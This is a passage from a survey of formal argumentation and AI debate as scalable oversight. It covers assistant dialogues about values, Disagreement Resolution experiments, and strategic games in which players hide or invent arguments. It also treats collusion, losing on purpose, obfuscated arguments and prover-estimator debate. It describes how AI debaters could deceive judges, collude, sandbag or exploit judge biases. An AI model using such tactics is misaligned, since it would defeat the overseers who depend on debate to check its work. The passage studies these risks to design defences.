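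In their simpler example, an AI assistant offers its user a week at a beach resort in Dubai or Miami. Both trips fit the scheme because each suits the user's budget and tastes, achieves the goal of going on holiday and promotes pleasure. The user can take only one, so the arguments for them attack each other. She prefers Miami, and when the assistant asks why, she says Dubai has unethical labour practices, according to Amnesty International.

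Her answer responds to one of the sixteen questions, whether the action harms some other value. It also fits another scheme, the argument from expert opinion, which has its own critical questions, such as whether the source is an expert on the matter. Nobody challenges Amnesty, so her argument defeats the one for Dubai, and the argument for Miami is in the grounded extension. The assistant plans a trip to Miami and, ideally, takes her reason into account in later decisions. If she had cited no source for the accusation, her argument would have been incomplete, and the one for Dubai would have stood until she supplied evidence.

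In a longer example, a person proposes making abortion illegal, and an imagined "Socratic" language model called SocrAPP asks why. She answers that abortion ends a life early. The model asks why that matters, and she says that all humans have a right to life. Her three remarks form a complete argument, in a version of the scheme that appeals to a right instead of a value. The model then asks the critical question of whether the action violates some other right, and raises a woman's right to choose. The two arguments attack each other until the person says that the right to life takes precedence. That preference favors her proposal until the model asks her to justify it.

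If nobody can settle which right comes first, the model can turn to consequences and cite studies showing that the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries. It could also ask for her view of the death penalty. If she supports it, she has contradicted her claim that all humans have a right to life, and she might amend the claim to exclude people who have killed.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want the model to help a person explore the ethical arguments without persuading her of any particular view. But every consideration that SocrAPP introduces in the example counts against her initial view. A model could equally have asked a supporter of abortion rights when a fetus acquires rights of its own. Whoever chooses the critical questions strongly influences where the conversation goes, and this format has no opponent to point out the questions that the model left unasked.

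A 2024 paper reported that language models could classify arguments by scheme but confused similar schemes, and had limited ability to identify which critical question an argument answered. Models have since become more useful for this work, and Henselmans and colleagues used one for both tasks in their 2026 study of moral dilemmas.

### Models that argue with their users

*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should be designed to question and rebut their users. The title adapts "stochastic parrots", a phrase for language models that produce likely text without understanding it. Posing as a child, the researchers asked ChatGPT how to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone, and it gave them a plan without asking the child's age or reasons. When they asked instead whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it said this depended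 on several factors and listed them. The wording of the question determined whether the user got a one-sided case or a balanced one.

Their alternative is a prompt that gives a model four characters. The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting beliefs, the Cynical parrot rebuts arguments, the Eclectic parrot suggests alternatives, and the Aristotelian parrot looks for fallacies. In one sample conversation, a child says that all their friends have new phones, and the Aristotelian parrot identifies this as an appeal to popularity.

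Musi and colleagues tried the prompt on three models but did not test whether it improved anyone's reasoning. They also say the parrots needn't always be accurate, because their purpose is to exercise the user's critical thinking. That may suit a child planning a conversation with their parents, but a supervisor needs to find out whether the answer is right. Persuasion can also help people reach the right answer. Musi and colleagues cite a study by Thomas Costello and others in which conversations with GPT-4 convinced people to abandon conspiracy beliefs.

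### The reply from the debate side

Supporters of AI debate can reply that joint inquiry assumes an AI system will be honest and volunteer everything relevant, which is what a supervisor needs to establish. If that were certain, the supervisor could simply ask the system whether it had sabotaged a piece of research. For a similar reason, Bowman didn't want to base debates on peer review.

A contest is meant to work without assuming the debaters are honest, because each gains by exposing the other. In the mammogram example, a rival program with access to the same records and a reward for defeating the procedure would have mentioned the pregnancy.

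The contest can still fail, because the rival may not find the concealed fact or the judge may not recognise that it matters. Competition can also make learning harder. Lechner and colleagues showed that debaters can learn some problems only when they cooperate.

The two sides also have different tasks in mind. In the conversation about Dubai, the user has the missing information and no motive to hide it from her assistant. Inquiry suits this task because the assistant is trying to find out what she values. When a supervisor checks an AI system's work, the system has the missing information and might have a motive to hide it. The tasks overlap when an AI system helps people decide what they value, since a system with aims of its own could steer them by choosing which objections to raise.

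### Disagreement Resolution

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares cooperation and contest experimentally. The researchers, most of them at the University of Chicago, drew on human mediation and on double crux, a technique for finding the specific point a disagreement depends on. They cite none of the formal work on inquiry, but their protocol has some of its features.

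Two expert models answer multiple-choice questions separately, and the researchers keep only the questions on which the models disagree and one is right. In each turn, a model reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every conflict between the two cases, and says which side has the stronger argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports low, medium or high confidence. The discussion stops when the models agree or after five turns. A weaker model acts as judge and may reject an answer even if both experts support it. In the debates used for comparison, each expert has to defend its original answer for five rounds.

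The 620 questions came from three expert-level question sets: GPQA (graduate science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers used two pairs of experts and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the judges and question sets.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
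|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Less accurate expert alone | 35.6 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| More accurate expert alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| Judge after reading two separate cases | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and in eight of them the difference was statistically significant. Debate did no better than picking one of the two experts' answers at random. But a supervisor who always trusted the more accurate expert would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than with Disagreement Resolution.

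The researchers addressed this by repeating the comparison on a subset in which each expert was right about half the time, so that favouring one wouldn't help. A simple average of the twelve results they report is about 59 percent for Disagreement Resolution and 42 percent for debate. The discussion therefore seems to bring out information that the judge couldn't get by picking a favourite. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, however, Disagreement Resolution helped the weakest judges most, while somewhat stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

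One example shows how the experts reach agreement, and how easily they could agree on a mistake. The puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and the question asks for the correct intermediate result. Claude answers 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answers 6, though it has no working solution that uses 6. After reading each other's reasoning, they swap answers, and in the next turn they swap back. In the third turn, GPT-4o adopts 3/7 again, and Claude keeps it after noticing that GPT-4o's method, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out a 7. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first turn, the two would have agreed on 6 and the discussion would have stopped.

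The judge would probably not have corrected the experts' mistakes. The experts agreed on at least 96 percent of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have come from experts who agreed on a wrong answer. The experts' confidence did little to reveal these errors, because they were usually confident when they ended a turn on a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-4o and Claude as experts, judges were right about 38 percent of the time after Disagreement Resolution and about 57 percent after reading two separate cases.

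The researchers describe their protocol as structurally safer than debate, since a liar can win a debate by being more convincing. But they assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that a fundamentally dishonest model would leave both methods "similarly vulnerable". In their closest test of manipulation, which used GPQA questions, they told experts to flatter the other side, or selected whichever of several messages the other expert found most persuasive. Accuracy stayed between about 67 and 71 percent, but the researchers did not tell experts to defend answers the experts thought were wrong.

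A supporter of debate could object that Disagreement Resolution is more vulnerable to a dishonest expert. In a debate, an honest expert has to keep arguing to the end, so the judge always hears a case against the lie. In Disagreement Resolution, if a liar convinces the other expert, no one is left to make that case, and the judge accepts the answer almost automatically. The experiments can't settle this, because they included no dishonest models and trained none of the experts with either method. Their experts were mostly trying to find the right answer, which favours inquiry.

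## Hiding, lying and colluding in formal argument games

Black and Hunter's guarantee for inquiry dialogues holds only if the participants volunteer what they know. Researchers in strategic argumentation dropped that assumption and studied players who choose, withhold or invent arguments to win. Like AI debaters, these players have opposed interests and private knowledge. But in most of this work they draw on a fixed set of arguments and a semantics determines the winner, so there is no judge who could be misled.

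### Games with private arguments

Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, defined a game of this kind on top of Dung's framework. Two players each hold private arguments and share a common pool that both can see. The proponent wants the grounded extension of the pool to contain a particular argument, and the opponent wants to keep it out. They take turns adding one or more of their private arguments to the pool, and a player loses if the pool does not meet her aim at the end of her turn. Neither player may take an argument back.

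Players have good reason to keep arguments to themselves. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with an exchange from a murder trial. The police have found the suspect's ID card near the scene, and he says that somebody stole it. The prosecutor says that only the suspect was near the scene at the time, and the suspect replies that he was at facility A. The prosecutor answers that nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so the card can't have been stolen. The prosecutor could not have made this argument before the suspect gave his alibi.

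In the bridge dispute, A is the argument that the bridge is safe because an inspector passed it, and B is that the inspector was not certified. C is that the register shows a valid certificate, and D is that a clerk copied the register entry from another inspector's file. Each argument after A attacks the one before it, so adding them to the pool in order reverses the verdict each time.

| Arguments in the pool | Grounded extension | Does the case for the bridge stand? |
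|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes |
| A and B | B | No |
| A, B and C | A and C | Yes |
| A, B, C and D | B and D | No |

Suppose that only the councillor has looked at the register, and that nobody knows about the clerk. The councillor raises B and keeps C to herself, and the engineer has no reply. The case for the bridge fails, although it would have succeeded if she had mentioned the register. Her objection may rest on true evidence, such as a published list that omits the inspector's name. A judge who checked every statement and applied grounded semantics correctly would still reach the wrong verdict, because the participants' combined evidence supports the case for the bridge.

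AI debate has a partial defence against this because the debaters are often copies of one model. If one of them knows about the register, the other probably does too. The private knowledge that matters most in AI debate is what both debaters know and the judge doesn't.

### How hard it is to choose a move

If both players knew all the arguments, they could work out the verdict at once and the game would last one move. When arguments are private, each player has to decide how much to reveal. Governatori and colleagues used small examples to show that no simple policy for this is safe. In their game, players argue with if-then rules instead of whole arguments, and once one player has used a rule, the other may use it too.

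Suppose the engineer can defend the bridge by citing the inspection. He can also argue that a diversion sends lorries over the bridge, so it carries heavy traffic, so it must be strong. The councillor knows that heavy traffic wears out bolts and that worn bolts of the type on this bridge are dangerous, but she has no argument of her own that the traffic is heavy. The engineer wins if he cites only the inspection, but bringing up the traffic gives her the premise she needs to argue that the bridge is dangerous.

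In other disputes, saying too little is a mistake. Suppose the councillor can argue that a recent flood damaged the bridge's piers, and the engineer knows that the piers stand on bedrock, which is a reason to think they survived. If he cites only the inspection, she can use the flood against him. If he also mentions the bedrock, the reasons for and against damage balance, so no conclusion follows about whether the piers were damaged, and her objection fails.

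A player therefore has to search among sets of arguments. Ten private arguments give about a thousand possible sets, and thirty give about a billion. Governatori and colleagues proved that deciding whether any set wins the current turn is NP-complete.

Showing that the problem is in NP is the easy half of the proof. Given a proposed set, a program can quickly check whether it wins, because the time needed to draw every conclusion in this logic grows in proportion to the number of rules.

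For the other half, the researchers translated a known NP-complete problem into a question about choosing a move. The "restoring sociality problem" concerns an artificial agent with beliefs, intentions and obligations. Some of its intentions prevent it from meeting an obligation. For example, an agent that must not disturb the neighbours might intend both to give a party and to give it at midnight. The question is whether the agent can drop some intentions to meet this obligation while still meeting all its other obligations. In the translation, each intention becomes a rule that a player may play or hold back, so choosing which intentions to keep becomes choosing which rules to play. Because the translation is quick, a fast method for choosing moves in every game would also solve the sociality problem quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

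Maher proved the same result for Dung's framework under grounded semantics. His proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting its variables to true or false. He also showed that choosing a move is at least this hard in structured systems such as ASPIC+ and assumption-based argumentation.

These theorems are about the worst case. A method that fails on a few contrived collections of arguments might do well in every dispute people actually have, and a player with ten arguments can try every set of them. The theorems also cover only the current turn, and a set that wins now may lose two turns later. A set that wins most of the time may also be good enough.

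These results also do not support Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Under grounded semantics the problem is NP-complete for both the proponent and the opponent, whichever of them is right. Governatori and colleagues in fact assume that the players know their private rules to be true. An AI debater faces a similar choice when it has room for only a few of its many points. But it composes its arguments as it goes instead of choosing them from a list, and it only needs to persuade a judge, which may be much easier than finding a set of arguments that wins by the rules.

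### When hiding and lying are pointless

Some researchers looked for rules under which players gain nothing by hiding arguments. In Rahwan and Larson's *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (2008), all participants simultaneously reveal a set of arguments, and the judge accepts the grounded extension of everything revealed. These rules are strategy-proof if each participant does best by revealing all the arguments she has, whatever the others do. Rahwan and Larson also assumed a verifier who expels anyone caught making up an argument. That leaves hiding as the only way to cheat, and they considered it "almost impossible to detect in practice".

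Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé's *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* shows that an agent can gain by hiding an argument. Its example is a chain of four arguments with the same shape as the bridge dispute. Suppose the engineer holds A, which he wants accepted, and has also found out about the clerk's mistake, D. The registrar holds C and the councillor holds B, and each wants their own argument accepted. If everybody reveals everything, the councillor wins. If the engineer hides D, the grounded extension is {A, C}, so he and the registrar both win.

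The researchers then looked for conditions under which nobody would be tempted. An argument indirectly attacks another if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. D indirectly attacks A, for example, through a chain of three attacks. If the number is even, the first argument indirectly defends the second, as C defends A.

| What participants can do | What each of them wants | Condition that makes honesty the best policy |
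|---|---|---|
| Hide arguments | To have as many of their own arguments accepted as possible | No participant's arguments attack each other, directly or indirectly |
| Hide arguments | To have one favourite argument accepted | No participant holds an argument that attacks their own favourite, directly or indirectly |
| Hide arguments, or put forward ones they don't have | To have one favourite argument accepted | The condition above, and every argument that defends a participant's favourite is one that participant already holds |

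Rahwan and Larson chose the goal in the first row with political debates in mind, where speakers lose face when an argument fails. The later paper treats it as more common for a speaker to have one favourite argument and use the others only to advance it.

Hiding arguments can also be pointless when these conditions fail. Suppose the engineer has a letter from the certifying board that defeats B without the register. A is then accepted whatever anyone else reveals, so he gains nothing by hiding D, even though D still attacks A indirectly. Rahwan and colleagues used an example of this form to show that the condition in the second row is sufficient but not necessary. All three of the engineer's arguments are accepted and he can't improve on that, so the example also counts against the 2008 paper, which presented the condition in the first row as necessary.

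Even so, the conditions are narrow. The second row requires that nobody at the meeting knows anything that could hurt their own case through any chain of replies, and most people who have studied a hard question know something awkward for their side. The third row is harder still to satisfy, because lying is pointless for everybody only when each participant already has every argument that could help them. The engineer doesn't hold C, which defends A, so he would gain by pretending to have seen the register entry if the registrar stayed at home. A language model that can invent a study can't meet this condition.

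AI debate therefore has to rely on checking to deter debaters from making things up. Bowman's rule that debaters must back factual claims with a source or with code that the judge can run does roughly the job of Rahwan and Larson's verifier. AI debate relies on the opponent to deter hiding. If the councillor also knows about the clerk's mistake, she will mention it, and the engineer gains nothing by keeping quiet. These rules are still not strategy-proof, because he would gain by keeping quiet if she forgot to mention it. But full disclosure by everyone is a Nash equilibrium here, which is the weaker kind of guarantee that Irving and colleagues hoped for.

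A more important assumption is that everyone discloses their arguments at the same time. Rahwan and Larson studied simultaneous disclosure because of the revelation principle, a standard theorem in economics. Under this principle, if some set of rules can produce the outcome a designer wants, then so can rules under which everyone reveals everything truthfully at the start. The judge then has to take in all the arguments at once, but AI debate is meant for judges who can't. These rules also protect only the verdict the judge would reach after hearing every argument, which may still be wrong about the bridge. Rahwan and Larson mention an earlier model by the economists Glazer and Rubinstein that is closer to the aims of AI debate. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that give a listener the best chance of reaching the right conclusion after hearing two debaters, though with only five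 possible arguments.

### Guessing what the other side knows

A player who can't see the opponent's arguments can still guess what they are. *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) gives each player a model of what the opponent knows, including what the opponent believes about that player. In the simplest version, the player treats this model as correct and picks the best move against it. A richer version uses probabilities to represent the player's uncertainty about the model.

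Suppose the engineer has time for only one reply to B. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the councillor can discredit the register, and a 20 percent chance that she can discredit the letter from the certifying board. He should use the letter, since it would then have an 80 percent chance of winning the argument and the register only 30 percent. In experiments, Rienstra and colleagues found that richer models of the opponent improved a player's results.

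*Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues* (Hadjinikolis, 2013) bases these probabilities on experience. If people who questioned the inspector's certificate in the past usually knew about the clerk as well, a player whose opponent questions the certificate should prepare for an argument about the clerk. Calculating the probabilities exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the amount of related information, so Hadjinikolis estimated them by random sampling.

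*Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) notes the lack of a clear formal account of why or how an opponent model would help a player. One difficulty is that the player has to guess both which arguments the opponent holds and how she chooses among them, and people often don't argue as a theory of best play predicts.

Players may also be unsure which arguments attack which. In *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, Grossi and van der Hoek studied how this affects the game for the grounded extension. Normally the proponent can force a win exactly when the extension contains his argument, but this guarantee assumes that both players know the attacks. A councillor who has heard about the clerk's copying, but doesn't see that it discredits the register, will let the engineer win a game he should have lost.

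An AI debater can probably model its opponent more easily, because it trains against a copy of itself and can use its own knowledge as a guide. Modelling the judge matters more. Most formal players have no judge to model, but Governatori and colleagues describe earlier work in which players are unsure how an adjudicator will receive an argument. Arguments in that work also have costs, so a player may do best to withdraw one. In training for AI debate, a system's reward depends on what its judge will believe. If the judge makes the same mistake repeatedly, training rewards the system for learning to exploit it.

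### Losing on purpose

All these results assume that the players are trying to beat each other. Maher also studied two kinds of corruption. In espionage, one player secretly learns the other's private arguments. In collusion, the two players agree in advance who will win, at the expense of whoever is relying on the result, such as a lawyer's client. To disguise what they are doing, corrupt players must make every move look like ordinary play.

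In the 2016 paper, Maher asked how much computing the corrupt players would need to exploit their advantage. He adapted the idea from research on voting, where elections get some protection because it is hard to work out how to manipulate them. Under grounded semantics, an honest player has to solve an NP-complete problem on each turn. Colluders have to find a series of legal moves that leaves the chosen loser with no legal reply. This question has the form "there is an x such that, for every y", and most theorists believe such questions are harder than NP. A spy has to find a plan that wins whatever the victim does, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

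Maher called the game resistant to corruption because cheating takes more computing than playing honestly. This too is a worst-case result, so it would not hinder colluders whose case is easy to compute.

The 2016 rules also allowed some blatant collusion. An example from Maher's *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) again fits the bridge dispute. In normal play, the engineer and the councillor put forward A, B, C and D in turn, and the engineer loses. Suppose the councillor wants the engineer to win. When she raises B, she adds that the clerk was on leave that month. This has nothing to do with her objection, and he answers with the register as before. Her own remark now defeats her usual reply, that the clerk copied the entry, so she has no move left and the engineer wins.

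Maher treats detecting such play as an audit, which needs a standard of conduct and a way to check that players followed it. The only standard in the 2016 rules was that a player may not give up while she still has a move, and the councillor followed it. Maher wanted a stricter standard that would never force an honest player to choose between obeying it and improving her chances.

One candidate rule was to require players to use as few arguments as possible on each turn, but this would hurt honest players. Suppose the councillor has to answer two arguments, and can use either one argument that defeats both or a separate argument against each. The rule would make her use the single argument. If the engineer can rebut it, he wins, whereas he might have been able to rebut only one of the two separate arguments.

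Maher settled on a milder rule, under which a player may not include an argument that she could drop while still winning the turn. The councillor may use her two separate arguments, since she needs both, but not the remark about the clerk's leave. He proved that honest players lose nothing by obeying the rule, because they can bring in an omitted argument later if they need it. With this rule, colluding took more computing than honest play for every goal he considered. Under the 2016 rules there had been exceptions in stable semantics, which leaves no argument undecided.

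The stricter standard still doesn't catch all collusion, and Maher showed that no standard could. In one of his games, the opponent has two replies to the opening argument, one that leads to her winning and one that leads to her losing. Colluders can agree on either. A rule forbidding one of the replies would decide the game in advance, and an honest player might have chosen that reply. Maher concluded that an audit can expose collusion only when the rules already leave just one possible winner. In other games, he thought, people would have to keep relying on the difficulty of the computation.

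Collusion would be a serious problem for AI debate, because the judge depends on each debater to expose the other. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent it, but Buhl and colleagues' safety case still needs assurance that debaters aren't holding back good strategies. Maher's barrier offers little protection against collusion between AI debaters, because his colluders have to construct a legal game that reaches the outcome they want under a fixed semantics, while AI debaters would only have to stage a debate that convinces the judge. Copies of the same model might not need to communicate to collude, since each could predict what the other would do.

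The audit would also be harder to carry out. To check that the loser had no move left, an auditor has to know which arguments the loser kept back, and nobody has a list of the arguments a language model could have made. Barnes and Christiano's format adds to the difficulty because debaters can't return to earlier points, so one could lose on purpose by pursuing a weak objection, and it would look like an ordinary mistake. Unlike Maher's auditor, an auditor of AI systems can replay the debate from the point where the loser chose that objection, with a different model in the loser's place. If the replacement found a much better objection every time, that would be a reason for suspicion, though the loser might simply have been worse at arguing.

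## Obfuscated arguments and the protocols built against them

An honest debater can lose despite trying its hardest if it knows that the opponent's argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. It loses by pursuing a weak objection, as a debater can do on purpose when it knows a better one. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in late 2019, after changing their rules to deal with evasive and ambiguous debaters, and found no further rule that fixed it.

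### An argument nobody could refute

Barnes and colleagues trace the problem to a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes, with Barnes arguing both sides. She believed that, ignoring friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. She defended the wrong answer by citing Bernoulli's principle, that pressure drops where a fluid flows faster, and arguing that one pipe would therefore have higher pressure and push its water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't say which step failed. The judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But the researchers wanted verdicts to rest on one small claim, since they didn't expect judges to be good at weighing two large arguments on subjects they don't understand.

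By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano could build an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw nobody can locate in reasonable time, for every physics question they were studying. However, Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that the team had written a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works or systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. She said an argument of this kind might look fishy to her in mechanics, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

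### One cracked bolt

Suppose one of a bridge's 1,024 bolts is cracked, and two debaters are arguing about whether all the bolts are sound. Both know from a vibration reading that one is cracked, but the reading doesn't show which one, and the judge can't interpret it. The dishonest debater argues that neither the north half nor the south half has a cracked bolt. When the honest debater disputes one half, the dishonest debater splits it again, and after ten splits the debate is about a single bolt, which the judge can inspect.

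The honest debater doesn't know which bolt is cracked, so she has to guess at every split. She reaches the cracked bolt about once in 1,024 debates, and in all the others the judge finds a sound bolt and the liar wins. The liar doesn't know where the crack is either, but he only has to replace an easy question, which the vibration reading answers, with a thousand hard ones.

The trick also works for claims that involve no search. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the liar picks a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false. For example, the liar might say that the steel came from the newer of two mills, and that if it did, the bridge is sound. Because the bridge is not sound, exactly one step is false. If the steel came from the newer mill, it is the second step, and otherwise it is the first. A debater who doesn't know where the steel came from can't tell which step to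 attack, and the liar can defend either one by splitting it in the same way.

### Why the lie stays hidden

In the PSPACE argument of Irving and colleagues, the debaters always know which branch contains the error. The later rule that lets debaters give up part of their score to choose the next topic depends on the same knowledge. The honest debater is willing to give up points because she expects to win them back when she reaches the mistake.

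Without that knowledge, the judge has to decide what to do when one debater alleges a flaw that nobody finds. In Barnes and colleagues' rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw in it, so obfuscated arguments win. The opposite rule would let a dishonest critic defeat any long, correct argument by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere, which would look almost the same to the judge as an honest objection to an obfuscated argument.

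| | Honest argument, dishonest critic | Obfuscated argument, honest critic |
|---|---|---|
| The arguer says | Every step holds | Every step holds |
| The critic says | Some step is wrong, but I can't say which | Some step is wrong, but I can't say which |
| A step checked at random | Always holds | Holds 1,023 times in 1,024 |

Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano partly mapped two honest arguments about physics as trees, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement over any claim at the end of a branch was between about 100 percent and 96 percent confidence. To side with the honest debater, judges would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

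A judge can sometimes tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. An honest debater can show that it is composite by running a primality test and proving that the test works. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some threshold and none above it. Barnes and Christiano expected the honest debater to win, because she might convince the judge that a mistake in her short proof would be easy to find, while a factor that disproved her opponent's claim would be hard to find. They found no such difference in the physics debates.

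Shortcuts raise the same difficulty as long chains of reasoning. An expert often trusts a shortcut because it has worked many times before. Barnes told Filan that an AI debater could defend such a shortcut by saying how well it had worked on each half of the training data and inviting a challenge. But no debater would remember the shortcut's record well enough to know which half to challenge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only arguments small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that they fail only if many steps are wrong.

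### Prover-estimator debate

The doubly-efficient protocols avoid the problem by making the arguer write out every step, but this gives up the reduction in work that made debate attractive for very long arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the branching but changes the opponent's job. Bob, the opponent, only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

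1. Alice, the prover, answers the question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for "yes". A random draw with that probability produces an answer, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
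4. A random draw from Bob's combinations shows what his new estimates imply about the claim. If they differ from his earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob was from the person's verdict.

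Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes rise from round to round.

A bridge has four bolts, one of them cracked. Alice says that all four are sound. Bob first says there is no chance of that, then says that exactly one is cracked and each is equally likely to be the one. Every draw from his estimates contains a cracked bolt, which agrees with his first answer, so Alice gains nothing. She must now pick a bolt and say whether Bob's 75 percent chance that it is sound is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.25 when the bolt is sound, three times in four, and loses 0.75 when it is cracked, so on average she gains nothing. If she had admitted that a bolt was cracked, she would have received the reward for matching Bob's first estimate.

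The debate must also protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a majority settles the question, and Bob says there is no chance that it works. To be consistent, he must doubt enough studies to overturn the majority, which is a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If he spreads his doubts evenly, he must lower the probability he gives each favourable study by 25 points. Alice picks one, a person reads it and confirms that it is favourable, and she gains 0.25. If Bob instead rates the studies honestly, he contradicts his first answer. The stakes in that round are a quarter as high, but the contradiction is total, so she again gains 0.25. His initial lie saved him only 0.0625.

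This works because no small error can overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this property with a number, ρ. If Bob's probability for every subclaim is within some small error of the truth, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times that error. In the drug example, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. When every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps, so it is 1,024 for an argument that lists every bolt on the larger bridge.

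### What the guarantee covers

If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a stable argument, she can earn a minimum reward against any Bob. If she often lies, some Bob with somewhat more computing power can hold her average reward below that level. He only needs to give probabilities that Alice can't improve on, even if he doesn't know where the flaws are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that, at equilibrium, she answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. A supervisor could also use her average reward as a sign of whether training had worked.

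The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply. In training, this would mean updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The proof constructs a suitable Bob by starting him with even odds and correcting him whenever Alice could exploit an error. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the proof shows that a good Bob exists but leaves it to training to find him. The computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims, because he must give a probability for every combination. One factor in the bound is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

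The original definition of stability, which used the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, made the main theorem wrong. A version corrected in July 2026 instead uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately.

Barnes had already commented on the first version under Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since rejecting everything that might be obfuscated easily stops liars. She also thought the protocol did not solve her original examples. Her criticism still applies after the repair. The protocol no longer rules out a proof that needs every step, but the proof's ρ is so large that Alice's reward becomes tiny and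 provides almost no training signal. Alice still loses if her only argument for a true claim is fragile.

Brown-Cohen and Irving accept this limitation because it leaves true claims unproved without letting false ones through. They also proved that a claim with enough independent evidence behind it always has a stable argument, which combines the evidence by voting. Someone must then judge whether the evidence is independent. For example, three newspapers that printed the same press release count as one source. Whether most important questions have stable arguments remains open, and Irving thought that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation.

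Other commenters asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the four-bolt example, she could pick a bolt she knew was sound and gain 0.25 every time. Irving replied that the debaters must be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee would fail if Alice were a stronger model. He also conceded that consistent human mistakes are a serious problem. If people tend to disbelieve gloomy claims, for instance, Alice can word her subclaims to take advantage of that.

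### Letting Bob choose at random

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, covers the same class of problems and gives Bob a simpler job. He checks Alice's answers at random, as in the example of the 99 papers, unless he can show that her case is too sensitive to mistakes.

Bob picks some subclaims with higher probability than others. Suppose Alice says the bridge is safe because the inspector was certified and the bridge passed at least two of three load tests. She claims that the inspector was certified and that the bridge passed all three tests, which makes four subclaims. If the conclusion is false, she must have lied about the certificate or about at least two tests. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, keeping the total as small as he can while making sure that every set of lies that could overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1. The certificate gets a weight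 of 1 and each test gets a half, for a total of 2.5. He picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so he picks the certificate 40 percent of the time and each test 20 percent.

Bob has a 40 percent chance of picking a lie if Alice lied about the certificate, and the same chance if she lied about two tests. Picking evenly among the four facts would catch a lie about the certificate only 25 percent of the time. The total weight, 2.5, is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate, and Bob's chance of picking a lie is always at least 1 in ρ. Alice loses at once if the total is above a limit fixed in advance.

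| | Prover-estimator debate | The October 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give a probability for every combination of subclaims | Weigh the subclaims and pick one at random |
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob |
| Where honesty pays | On average over many questions | On each question |
| When honest play is best | When Alice commits first and Bob adapts to her | Whatever the other debater does |

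The last row is the main improvement. Bob can now calculate his strategy without knowing anything about Alice, so training doesn't have to discover a reply to each new way of lying. He needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which parts are true.

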